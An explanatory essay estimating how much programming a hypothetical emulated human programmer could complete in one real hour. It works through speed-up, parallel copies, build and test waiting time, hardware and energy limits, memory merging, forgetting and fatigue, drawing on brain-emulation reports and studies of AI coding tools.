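# How Much Work a Fast Emulated Programmer Could Do in One Hour with Parallel Threads

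## What the question asks and how many hours of thought one hour contains

An emulated programmer is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces the mind of one skilled human programmer, with that person's abilities and no more. Since it would be software, it could in principle run much faster than a living brain, and an operator could run many copies at once. The question is how much programming one copy, or many together, could finish in one hour of real time.

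Jacob Cannell raised a version of this question in 2011, in a post on fast minds and slow computers. He imagined an artificial brain that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that it experiences a year about every thirty seconds, and he argued that its computers would be too slow for it to do much engineering. In 2014 the economist Robin Hanson, who was writing a book on a society of brain emulations, asked the software engineers among his readers how emulated engineers would work. He suggested that emulations would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, and that one engineer could sketch a design and then split into temporary copies that each build a part.

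### What exists today

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) that has learned from one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The emulated programmer is an emulation in this sense, which is why we can assume it has all of the original's skill, including what the original never wrote down.

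Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of mouse and human brains are still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses (the contacts between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Nobody has yet uploaded even a fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had done so, with a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what researchers measured from what they assumed. The map of the fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses, and it supplies the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. The standard model built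 on it gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. After a second wave of demonstrations in September, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". His title refers to a demonstration in which a fly brain plays a rhythm game. Its maker had admitted that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others.

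The closest evidence therefore comes from AI coding agents, programs in which a language model reads code, edits files, runs tests and continues until it marks the task as done. Agents write faster than people, and one person can run many at once. They also wait for the same compilers and test suites as an emulated programmer would.

Agents differ from an emulated programmer in two ways that matter here. An agent's ability is uneven, so it may solve a hard problem and then botch an easy one, while the emulated programmer is, by definition, as reliable as the person was. An agent also has a limited context, meaning the amount of text it can take into account at one time, whereas a human programmer remembers a codebase from months of working on it. A team of emulations might therefore well do better where a team of agents fails through confusion or forgetting, but there is no reason to expect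 emulations to lose less time to a slow machine.

### Clocks, copies and machines

*Real time* is time measured by an ordinary clock outside the computer. *Subjective time* is time as the emulated programmer experiences it, which is real time multiplied by the speed-up. At a thousand times human speed, the programmer would experience 50 hours, more than a full working week, in the three minutes a kettle takes to boil.

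The *speed-up*, written *s*, is the number of hours of human-equivalent thought that one copy completes in one real hour. Only thought of the usual quality counts. For example, someone who plays a recorded lecture at double speed has a speed-up of 2 if they follow it as well as they would at normal speed.

A *thread* here is one running copy of the programmer's whole mind. In ordinary computing, the word means a sequence of instructions within a program. With *n* threads, *n* copies think at once. A single thread can also work on one task while it waits for another, as a cook chops onions while the rice boils. This *task switching* fills waiting time but adds no thinking capacity. A *thread-hour* is one subjective hour of work by one thread.

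*Machine time* is the real time a computer spends compiling a program (translating it into a form the processor can run), testing it or running it. It does not shrink when the programmer thinks faster. A *test cycle* is one round of changing the code, building it, running it and seeing the result. If building and testing take 30 seconds of real time and the speed-up is 1,000, the programmer waits 8 hours and 20 minutes of subjective time, about a working day, for each result.

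### The raw budget

Multiplying speed by copies gives the number of hours of thought that one real hour contains:

raw budget = *s* × *n* thread-hours per real hour

The reference case has 100 threads, a speed-up of 1,000 and a test cycle of 30 seconds of real time. Hanson thought that speed-up was typical, and a hundred threads make a large software team. The two comparison cases are the same hundred threads at a modest speed-up of 10 and a single mind at Cannell's speed-up of a million. The arithmetic does not depend on how fast an emulation could really run.

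| Case | Speed-up (*s*) | Threads (*n*) | Subjective hours per thread | Raw budget (thread-hours) | Work-years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest speed, many copies | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Reference case | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| One very fast mind | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

The last row is also about 114 years around the clock, longer than almost any human life and far longer than any career.

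Equal totals of thread-hours can allow very different kinds of work, depending on how many hours each thread has, which the fourth column shows. A budget of 100,000 thread-hours could come from the reference case, from one thread at a speed-up of 100,000, or from 100,000 threads at ordinary human speed. In the last arrangement, each programmer has a single hour, barely enough to find their way around a large codebase, and adding more programmers doesn't give any of them more time. At a speed-up of 10, each thread has 10 hours, or one long day. In the reference case, each thread has 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, and could follow a difficult line of thought for weeks.

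The raw budget is an upper limit on hours of thought. No thread can think for more than *s* hours in a real hour, and several things can reduce that, including rest and waiting. A thousand subjective hours is about six weeks, in which a person who works 40 hours a week would work about 238 hours. A hundred threads on that schedule would work some 23,800 hours, or 12 work-years instead of 50. An operator might recover much of the loss by restarting from rested copies, though those copies would remember less. As for waiting, a thread in the reference case that thinks for eight hours, starts a build, and has nothing else to do until the result arrives would spend slightly more than half its time idle.

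### Three measures of work

"Work" can mean the hours of thought that go into a job, the code that comes out, or the number of finished jobs that pass their tests. People rarely distinguish the three in everyday talk, and for an ordinary human programmer they rise and fall roughly together. Recent data on AI tools show that they can diverge widely when one part of the process speeds up and the rest does not.

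Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared their output at successive stages. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the comparison level. Commits, which record bundles of related changes, rose to 2.8 times. Pull requests, which submit changes for others to review and merge into the main version, rose to 2.5 times. Releases, which package the project under a version number, rose to only 1.3 times.

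Their explanation is that AI output and human effort complement each other at every stage, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and grows as one becomes able to replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. A small example gives a feeling for that number. Let *X* be the code that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort there, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight (a simplification for the example, not an estimate from the paper). With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the stage is

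*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *X* while *H* stays at 1 raises *Y* by 21%. Making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%, so code beyond the first doubling adds little.

The developers in this study still reviewed code and planned releases at human speed, while an emulated team would speed up its reviewers as well as the people who write its code. The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for emulated programmers. The study is also observational, covers little of companies' private software, and measures quality only indirectly. But the figures do rule out lines of code as a measure of anything a user would recognise as progress. In four large app marketplaces, the same paper found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

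*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, doubling the load on each reviewer. The company coped by relying less on human review and more on automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Quality did not visibly collapse. Pull requests that undo earlier changes grew more slowly than pull requests overall, though this is a crude measure that misses faults nobody has noticed yet. An emulated team would also have to decide how much checking to do. Time spent on review would come out of the same raw budget as time spent writing and would count fully as thought. It would add no code, but it might determine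 whether the job was finished.

We can infer little about finished jobs from the raw budget, because the formula leaves out how large a job is, how many of its steps must wait for earlier ones, and how often the first attempt turns out wrong. A job that needs more sequential tests than fit in the hour will stay unfinished, whatever the values of *s* and *n*.

The word "finished" is also somewhat imprecise. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether an AI system's fix works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%, which shows how much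 the verdict depends on the reviewer. After an adjustment for that noise, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would still have been rejected. Some did not solve the problem or broke other code, and some were just badly written.

Half is probably too harsh a discount for an emulated programmer. The agents had one attempt each, while a skilled human would revise the work to answer a reviewer's objections and resubmit it. The newest model in the study also dates from late 2025. But if the maintainer is an ordinary person outside the computer, a half-hour review would keep each waiting thread in the reference case idle for 500 subjective hours, half its total, so the hour leaves little time for outside review. Passing the tests is therefore the most demanding standard the emulated team could meet without outside help, and a maintainer would still return some of the jobs that pass.

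## How fast an emulated programmer might run

The raw budget rests on an assumed speed-up. Whether the real figure would be closer to Hanson's thousand or Cannell's million depends on what hardware could do and what it would cost.

### What the speed-up measures

In principle the speed-up is easy to measure. It is the time the original programmer takes to complete a task divided by the time the emulation takes to complete the same task equally well, excluding any time spent waiting for a computer.

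This ratio is different from a processor's clock rate, though people often confuse the two. An AI chip ticks about a billion times a second and synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, but this doesn't mean the chip thinks at least ten million times faster, because each step of its work takes many ticks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the timing for one chip, the Nvidia A100. Even the smallest multiplication of two matrices (the grids of numbers on which a neural network runs) takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model needs some 200 of these in a row for each token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token, so a chip that ticks 1.4 billion times a second produces about 50 tokens a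 second.

Speed also differs from intelligence. A commenter on that post pointed out that in 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time to think, so their speed-up was well below 1 even though they were strong. An emulated programmer at a speed-up of 1,000 would have an ordinary mind and a great deal of time, but it might never solve a problem that the original could not solve in any amount of time.

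### Cannell's million

Cannell reached his figure by imagining hardware that copies the brain's layout. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and he gave each one a memristor, an electronic component that stores a value in its resistance. A memristor can hold the strength of a connection and apply it to a passing signal in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer has to fetch each number from memory. Cannell estimated the total memory at a couple of hundred terabytes, which would cost about $200,000 at the prices he expected within a few years.

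The figure of a million comes from the switching rate. Silicon circuits switch billions of times a second, which Cannell took to be millions of times faster than neurons. In his design every synapse has its own component, so synapses don't have to take turns using the same hardware, and each switch can move the whole brain forward a step. Comparing clock rates is therefore more reasonable for this design than for an A100.

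He also estimated that about 100 gigabits a second flow between the regions of a brain, so an emulation running a million times faster would need to carry 100 petabits a second. He hoped that optical links, then under development at IBM and Intel, would eventually handle that much data. The finished machine might draw a megawatt and cost millions of dollars.

Some readers of the post objected that a synapse does more than store a number. It grows, and where it connects is part of what the brain computes. Others thought Cannell had skipped most of the difficulty, which is getting from a fast artificial neuron to a working cortex and then to one particular person's mind. He had assumed a complete understanding of the brain's circuits, which he thought was not far off for the cortex. Fifteen years later, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), nobody can fully understand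 what each neuron is doing at a given time, and describing single regions of a mouse brain still takes a tremendous effort.

Even if we accept the design, Cannell's figure of one megawatt looks far too low. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts. Nvidia's H100 chip does about the same on 700 watts. Running a million times as fast as the brain would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts, which is the output of a power station. To run on one megawatt, Cannell's machine would have to be 700 times as efficient as the H100 and 20 times as efficient as the brain. A speed-up of 1,000 would take 1,000 H100s and 0.7 megawatts.

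The hardware's size is another problem. In the comments on the post about clock speeds, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that hardware with a separate multiplier for every connection could run a network one to two million times faster than the brain. A critic replied that 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole chip could tick at most 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer responded that nobody builds large machines around a single clock.

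Distant parts of an emulated brain don't have to work in lockstep, since those of a real brain don't either, but they do eventually need each other's signals. A nerve signal travelling at 30 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in about 5 milliseconds. At a speed-up of a million, the emulated signal has to arrive within 5 nanoseconds, and light travels only 1.5 metres in that time. The whole emulation would have to fit inside a large cupboard and, at the H100's efficiency, get rid of 700 megawatts of heat. At a speed-up of 1,000, light has time to travel 1.5 kilometres, so the machine could be as large as a data centre. A speed-up of 1,000 is therefore a much safer assumption than a million, even if one accepts everything else Cannell assumed.

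### Hanson's thousand

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses economics to estimate the typical speed, by asking what speeds emulations would choose to pay for in a society where they do most of the work. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. The hardware cost of each hour an emulation experiences is therefore about the same at any speed in that range, and the typical speed depends on how emulations live and work.

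Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks and jobs to change along with it. This favors faster emulations, because the jobs of those running slower than about a thousand times human speed would change before their careers were over. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience 83 years in a month of real time, enough for a whole career.

The need to communicate across a city limits how fast an emulated programmer would run. Two emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. A human reaction time of a tenth of a second becomes a tenth of a millisecond at a speed-up of 1,000, and in that time light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Emulations at this speed can still meet colleagues across most of a city, but much faster ones would have to move their hardware closer together.

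Neither consideration limits what hardware can do or matters much to a team that works for one hour. A hundred programmers in one building don't need to talk to a whole city, and no job will disappear within the hour. Hanson also expects managers and programmers to be among the fast workers. He thinks speeds will cluster at levels about a factor of eight apart, so the next level above the typical one would be around 8,000. A thousand is therefore, if anything, a cautious figure for programmers in the world he describes.

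### How fast brain simulations run now

Simulations of human-sized networks have not yet reached a speed-up of 1. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, that ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer. A later model of the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran on 14,012 graphics chips. It was 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired, which is a speed-up of about 0.01.

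Both models are also far simpler than an emulation would be. They connect their neurons by statistical rules, because nobody has mapped the connections in a human brain. Simulations with more realistic neurons are currently much smaller. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with biophysically detailed neurons. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer.

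Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, so nobody knows how much computing power it needs either. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for one human brain in real time. At 10¹⁵, the reference case would need about 100,000 H100s, the size of the Colossus cluster that xAI had already assembled when they wrote. At 10¹⁸, still near the bottom of the range, it would need a thousand such clusters. These figures cover only arithmetic, and they identify memory and the links between chips as the tighter limits for brains of mammalian size.

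Peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, but the bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. The whole-brain model would have to run at least 65,000 times faster to reach a speed-up of 1,000. That would take about 20 years if its speed grew with processing power, and about 66 years if it grew with bandwidth. Better software could shorten either estimate. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a signal arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. But adding the detail that the model leaves out would lengthen both estimates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts even a first human brain simulation "likely a few decades away". A thousandfold speed-up is a supposition about what might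 follow, and no existing system comes near it.

### Speed or copies

An operator with a fixed amount of hardware can run more threads or run fewer threads faster. If the hardware each thread needs is proportional to its speed, the raw budget *s* × *n* (speed times number of threads) is the same either way.

For the same total subjective time, one fast thread is worth at least as much as several slower ones, because a thread at speed *ns* can do in sequence whatever *n* threads at speed *s* do in parallel. If four separate jobs each need 10 subjective hours, four threads at a speed-up of 1,000 finish them all after 36 seconds. One thread at 4,000 finishes the first after 9 seconds and the last after 36. If the jobs are instead four stages of one job, each depending on the one before, the fast thread still needs 36 seconds, but the four slower threads need 144 because only one can work at a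 time. The fast thread also doesn't have to brief other threads or merge their work.

Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work through short-lived copies, which start rested and end when the task is done. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. The saving doesn't depend on running the copies side by side, because a fast machine could run them one after another.

The argument fails if the cost of hardware rises faster than its speed. Hanson's assumption that the two rise in proportion rests on the fact that a brain's neurons all work at once. In a slow emulation, each chip simulates many neurons in turn. To double the speed, the operator buys twice as many chips and gives each one half as many neurons. This works until every neuron has its own circuit. Beyond that point, only faster switching helps, and chips use more energy per operation the faster they run.

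Communication between chips raises the cost well before then. Suppose each chip simulates a small cube of brain tissue and exchanges signals only with its neighbours. With 1,000 times as many chips, each cube has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface, so it sends a hundredth as many signals per subjective second. Because the emulation also runs 1,000 times as fast, each chip carries ten times the traffic. In general, traffic per chip grows as the cube root of the speed, and long-range connections would make it grow faster.

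To see how much this matters, let the cost of one thread grow as *s*ᵃ. A fixed sum then buys a number of threads proportional to 1/*s*ᵃ, and

total thread-hours per real hour = *n* × *s* ∝ *s*^(1−a)

The table shows what remains of the total when an operator raises the speed-up from 10 to 1,000 without spending more.

| Cost exponent (*a*) | Share of thread-hours that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 (Hanson's assumption) | 100% |
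| 1.1 | 63% |
| 4/3 (the price of a chip rises in step with its traffic) | 22% |
| 2 | 1% |

At an exponent of 4/3, the operator loses nearly four-fifths of the total subjective hours, but each remaining thread has 1,000 subjective hours instead of 10. That trade would suit a job whose steps depend on one another, but not a thousand small unrelated repairs.

Running more copies of a language model is much cheaper than running one copy faster. The A100 that takes 20 milliseconds to generate one token can serve many requests in the same time, so additional copies cost little until the chip is full, while extra speed requires different hardware. The savings might be smaller for emulations. All copies of a model can share one stored set of connection strengths, but emulations that learn different things would each need their own.

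Slow machines are the other exception. If a single thread at a speed-up of 100,000 replaces the hundred threads of the reference case, each 30-second test cycle lasts 833 subjective hours for it. The thread can switch tasks during the wait, or the operator can pause it and use the hardware for something else, but a single job may gain little from the extra speed. Suppose a job needs a test after every 8 hours and 20 minutes of subjective thought. At a speed-up of 1,000, each round takes 30 seconds of thinking and 30 of testing. At 100,000, it takes just over 30 seconds, so a hundredfold increase in speed does not quite double the pace. An operator with other jobs waiting would do better to spend the money on copies.

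### Converting tokens into hours of thought

AI coding agents already exist, so it would be useful to know how much faster they work than people. Their makers measure output in tokens per second. Someone on an internet forum converted this into human terms and calculated that a model must produce 240 tokens a second to work 1,000 times as fast as a person.

At three-quarters of a word per token, 240 tokens a second is 180 words a second. The calculation implicitly assumes a human rate of one word a second, which makes the model 180 times as fast. A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person who does six hours of intensive work a day, five days a week, works 30. This multiplies the advantage by 5.6, to 1,008.

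The table applies the same steps to the A100's 50 tokens a second and to a faster system from 2025. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* reports that hardware from the chip maker Cerebras ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at 1,500 tokens a second.

| Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of one word per second | Multiple with rest included |
|---|---|---|---|
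| 50 | 37.5 | 38 | 210 |
| 240 | 180 | 180 | 1,008 |
| 1,500 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 6,300 |

Even 1,500 is probably far from the limit. The same essay lists ten ways to go faster, such as shorter chains of reasoning and chips with a model permanently wired into them. Together, by the essay's guess, they might cut the time for a small program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

The rest factor should be left out for work that lasts one hour, because it compares a machine's week with a person's, while the speed-up compares hours of thought. A programmer doesn't sleep during a working hour, and an emulation would tire as the original did. Without the rest factor, 240 tokens a second is 180 times human speed, and reaching 1,000 times human speed would take about 1,333 tokens a second.

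The estimate depends even more on the assumption of one word a second. That is roughly the speed of a quick typist, but programmers spend much of their time reading and thinking. If a programmer writes 100 lines of ten tokens each in a six-hour day, that is one token every 22 seconds, and a model at 240 tokens a second would produce code about 5,000 times as fast. If instead the model has to write ten words of reasoning for each word a person would think, its advantage falls from 180 times to 18. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300.

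Neither conversion accounts for quality. A model with fewer layers produces tokens faster but usually gives worse answers, and speed-up by definition counts only thought of the usual quality. If a model writes a program 1,000 times as fast as a person but needs five attempts to get it right, its speed-up on that job is at most 200.

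## What a thread is, and what each thread remembers

Speed determines how much one copy can think in an hour. The output of a hundred copies also depends on what each one knows and whether one can use what another has learned. "Parallel threads" could mean one mind that switches between tasks, separate copies that never rejoin, or copies that can pool their memories.

### Switching, copying and merging

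A mind that switches between jobs while it waits for builds is still one thread. Switching brings it closer to the reference case's limit of 1,000 hours of thought in a real hour but can't raise that limit.

Separate copies do add thinking capacity. An operator loads the programmer's saved state onto more hardware, and from then on each copy thinks on its own. The copies share only the memories from before the split. If one works out why the billing code fails on leap days, the others won't know until it tells them or writes it down. By the end of the hour, the copies have lived through a combined 100,000 hours, and each remembers only its own 1% of that time.

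Copies that could merge would think for the same 100,000 hours, but one mind could afterwards remember what all of them had learned, without anyone having to explain it.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe one way to join two minds, which is to connect two brains as the halves of a single brain are connected, through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Cutting that bundle leaves a patient with two separate centres of attention, so they expect that joining two brains would produce one mind with one focus of attention. That would be a loss for a programming team, because two threads would become one while connected. To let separate streams of thought share a memory, software would have to combine the changes each stream makes to the synapses.

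Copies of the same person have an advantage here over strangers, since every synapse that existed at the split has a counterpart in the other copy. An operator could try simply adding up the changes. If *w*₀ is the strength of a synapse at the split, and copies A and B change it by Δ_A and Δ_B, the merged strength would be

*w* = *w*₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B

Suppose a synapse's strength starts at 0.5. Copy A raises it to 0.7 while learning the database code, and copy B lowers it to 0.3 while learning the network code. Adding both changes returns the strength to 0.5, so the synapse no longer contributes to either memory. Brains spread each memory over many synapses and use each synapse for many memories, so collisions like this would probably be common. Nobody knows how much the merged mind would lose.

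Merging is the strongest of the three assumptions because it requires knowing how the brain stores memories, whereas an operator can copy a file without understanding its contents. Hanson assumes that emulations will arrive while brains are still poorly understood, so people will be able to copy them but not usefully reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. His 2014 sketch of an engineer who splits into copies also did not assume that anyone could merge them afterwards.

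*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a process that would achieve part of the effect of merging. A digital person makes hundreds of copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, keeps only the most successful copy, and makes many copies of it. If a hundred copies each work for 10 hours, the next hundred all inherit the winner's 10 hours of memories, whereas a merged mind would have 1,000 hours. This works well when the copies compete on one problem, because the memory of 99 failed attempts is worth little. But if each copy has built a different part of a program, keeping only one copy means losing the only programmer who fully understood each of the other parts.

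### A hundred projects at once

A commenter on Cannell's 2011 post argued that a fast mind could get around slow computers by switching tasks. He wrote games in his spare time and ran scientific simulations, and he estimated that he spent about 10% of his time waiting for simulations to finish. Even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait for them, so it would work only ten times as fast as he did. But his current game had a list of well over a hundred separate items. With a fast mind, he said, he would write the code for all of them, compile it in one batch, and gain another factor of a hundred, for a total speedup of 1,000.

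The extra factor of a hundred depends on a computer that can build a hundred programs as quickly as one. It applies only to the list as a whole, since each item still progresses just ten times as fast as before.

Cannell objected that the programmer would have to remember work from a year earlier. At a speed-up of a million, a 30-second build lasts 347 subjective days, so when the first project's result comes back, the programmer has just finished writing the hundredth. They make a correction, and the next result takes another year. The reader admitted that this would not be an ideal way to write code, but answered that the programmer would have so much thinking time that they could relearn the code from scratch after every test and write documentation to make relearning easier.

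Cannell was right that the programmer would forget a great deal. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers to name a file they had worked on and to rate, without looking at it, how well they still knew it. They compared the answers with the files' edit histories and with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed:

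*R* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *R* is the share of familiarity that remains after *t* days, and *m* is the strength of the memory. For the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median *m* was 65 days, so half the familiarity is gone after about 45 days. By this curve, about 0.5% remains after 347 days.

The data don't fully support that last figure. The ratings were subjective, the scale ran from 1 to 9 so it couldn't record complete forgetting, and the researchers excluded anyone whose last edit was more than a year old. Repetition also helped a lot. One developer who had edited a file on 11 days still rated their knowledge of it at 8 after 299 days. Cannell's programmer would return to each project after every build, so later rounds would probably need less relearning than the first.

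The reader's answer holds up fairly well. With a 40-hour week, 347 days contain about 2,000 working hours, or 20 for each of the hundred projects. If relearning a project takes 5 of those hours, the programmer loses a quarter of that working time, but every project still gets its 120 test results per real hour. Relearning adds no real time as long as it fits into a wait that would happen anyway. It would no longer fit if the projects were so large that 20 hours was not enough to relearn one and make progress on it.

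The programmer would experience 114 years in that hour, which is a harder problem. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones.

### What switching costs at lower speeds

At a speed-up of 1,000, the same build lasts 8 hours and 20 minutes for the programmer, who keeps 99.5% of their familiarity according to the forgetting curve. The main burden of switching at that speed is the ordinary effort of picking up interrupted work, which researchers have measured in living programmers.

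Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed recordings of almost 10,000 programming sessions by 85 people, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. Of the sessions that included editing, only 10% had a first edit within a minute, and about 30% had none for more than half an hour. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* puts the usual delay at 10 to 15 minutes. Some of this time isn't wasted, because programmers also have to read code when nobody has interrupted them. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that the longest delays came from debugging.

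A 15-minute delay to get back into the code is 3% of an 8-hour-20-minute wait, so a thread in the reference case should nearly always switch to another job if it has one. But at a speed-up of 10, the build takes only 5 subjective minutes, and getting back into the code would take the programmer longer than waiting for the build.

| Speed-up | Subjective length of a 30-second test cycle | Familiarity left afterwards, by the forgetting curve | Sensible use of the wait |
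|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | over 99.9% | Wait, or do something small |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 99.5% | Work on another job |
| 1,000,000 | 347 days | about 0.5% | Work on many jobs and relearn each one |

A thread that switches may lose more than the time it takes to resume. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier analysis of developers who worked on two or more projects in a typical day and spent 17% of their effort on interruptions between projects. A thread in the reference case that lost 17% of its 1,000 hours would keep 830. If it instead sat idle during each build, and each build took as long as the thinking before it, it would keep 500.

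Their own study covered 4,910 recorded tasks by 17 developers. Switches that developers chose to make were more disruptive than those that came from outside, in that the task stayed suspended longer and more interruptions piled up in the meantime. Most of the 132 developers who answered a survey believed the opposite. Neither measure of disruption directly reflects the quality of the code.

At another company, developers never went back to 29% of the tasks they had switched away from. Some of those tasks may not have been worth finishing, but a mind with dozens of open tasks could easily lose track of a few worthwhile ones.

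### Pausing a copy instead

Cannell and his reader both assumed that the programmer stays awake during a build. A later forum post on emulated researchers suggested pausing a mind that has nothing useful to do and running another on the same hardware. The operator would always run whichever mind could think most usefully at that moment, or could use the hardware to run the experiment itself.

No subjective time passes for a paused copy. When the build finishes, the copy resumes mid-thought with nothing forgotten. Suppose the operator of the reference case has hardware for 100 running copies and stores 200 minds in pairs. One member of each pair thinks for 30 real seconds while the other's program builds, and then they swap. There are still 100 threads, because only 100 copies think at once, and the raw budget is still 100,000 thread-hours. But the operator can use nearly all of it, and each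 mind lives through only 500 subjective hours.

Pausing also answers Cannell's objection at the speed he uses. The operator makes a hundred copies, gives each one project, and pauses it while its program builds. Each copy works for about three and a half days per round. Over 120 rounds it ages 14 months instead of 114 years, and it never has to relearn anything.

The disadvantage is that no single mind knows all hundred projects. This hardly matters if the projects are unrelated, but if they are parts of one program, a mind that had worked on all of them might notice a conflict that a hundred specialists would miss.

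### Storage for each copy

Every extra mind also needs computer memory, whether it is running or paused. At Cannell's estimate of about 200 terabytes and $200,000 per brain, the 100 minds of the reference case would need about 20,000 terabytes and $20 million, and the paired arrangement would need twice as much. Running a mind faster takes no extra memory, so one thread at a speed-up of 100,000 would have the same raw budget as the reference case with a hundredth of the memory.

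Pausing only works if the operator can swap minds quickly. If a thousand chips share one emulation of 200 terabytes, each chip holds 200 gigabytes. For the swap to take no more than a tenth of a 30-second turn, each chip would have to load its share in 3 seconds, which is about 67 gigabytes a second. The operator could avoid the transfer by keeping both minds in the chips' own memory, which would then have to be twice as large.

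Copies that split recently would still share most of their synapses, so an operator might store the original once and keep only the differences. Frequent backups would make this essential. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every 5 subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 real seconds at a speed-up of 1,000. At that rate, a hundred threads would make 1.2 million copies in an hour, which would fill 240 million terabytes if each took the full 200 terabytes.

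### Fatigue and short-lived copies

A thread's 1,000 subjective hours last about 42 days, and on a 40-hour week it would work for only about 238 of those hours. Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics who perhaps work 12 hours a day, which would give 500 hours of work. Faster hardware doesn't reduce the share of time a thread needs for rest, because its mind also tires 1,000 times as fast by an outside clock.

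Hanson's "spurs", copies that each last at most one working day, would avoid this loss. Many of their tasks take only a subjective hour.

At a speed-up of 1,000, a ten-hour stint takes 36 real seconds. The hardware for one thread could run a hundred such copies one after another in a real hour, all starting from the same rested state. Across all the threads in the reference case, that would make 10,000 copies. None of them would need to sleep, so all 100,000 thread-hours would be available for work.

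But each copy's memories end with it, and the next one knows only what its predecessor wrote down. If a stint lasts *T* hours and a copy spends *h* of them reading the notes it was left and writing notes for its successor, the share left for the job is

1 − *h*/*T*

If a short-lived copy spends an hour and a half of a ten-hour stint reading and writing, 85% of the stint is left for work. If it spends five hours, 50% is left, the same share as for a long-lived copy that works 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies are therefore better for any job that a programmer can hand over in less than five hours. A subtle fault in a large program might well take longer than that to explain.

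An operator can shorten the handover by starting from a better-informed copy. One copy studies the codebase, rests, and becomes the saved state from which all the others start. If this takes 100 subjective hours, it takes 6 minutes of the real hour. Teaching one copy instead of a hundred saves hardware but no real time, because a hundred copies studying in parallel would also finish in 6 minutes. To save real time, the operator must prepare the saved state before the hour begins.

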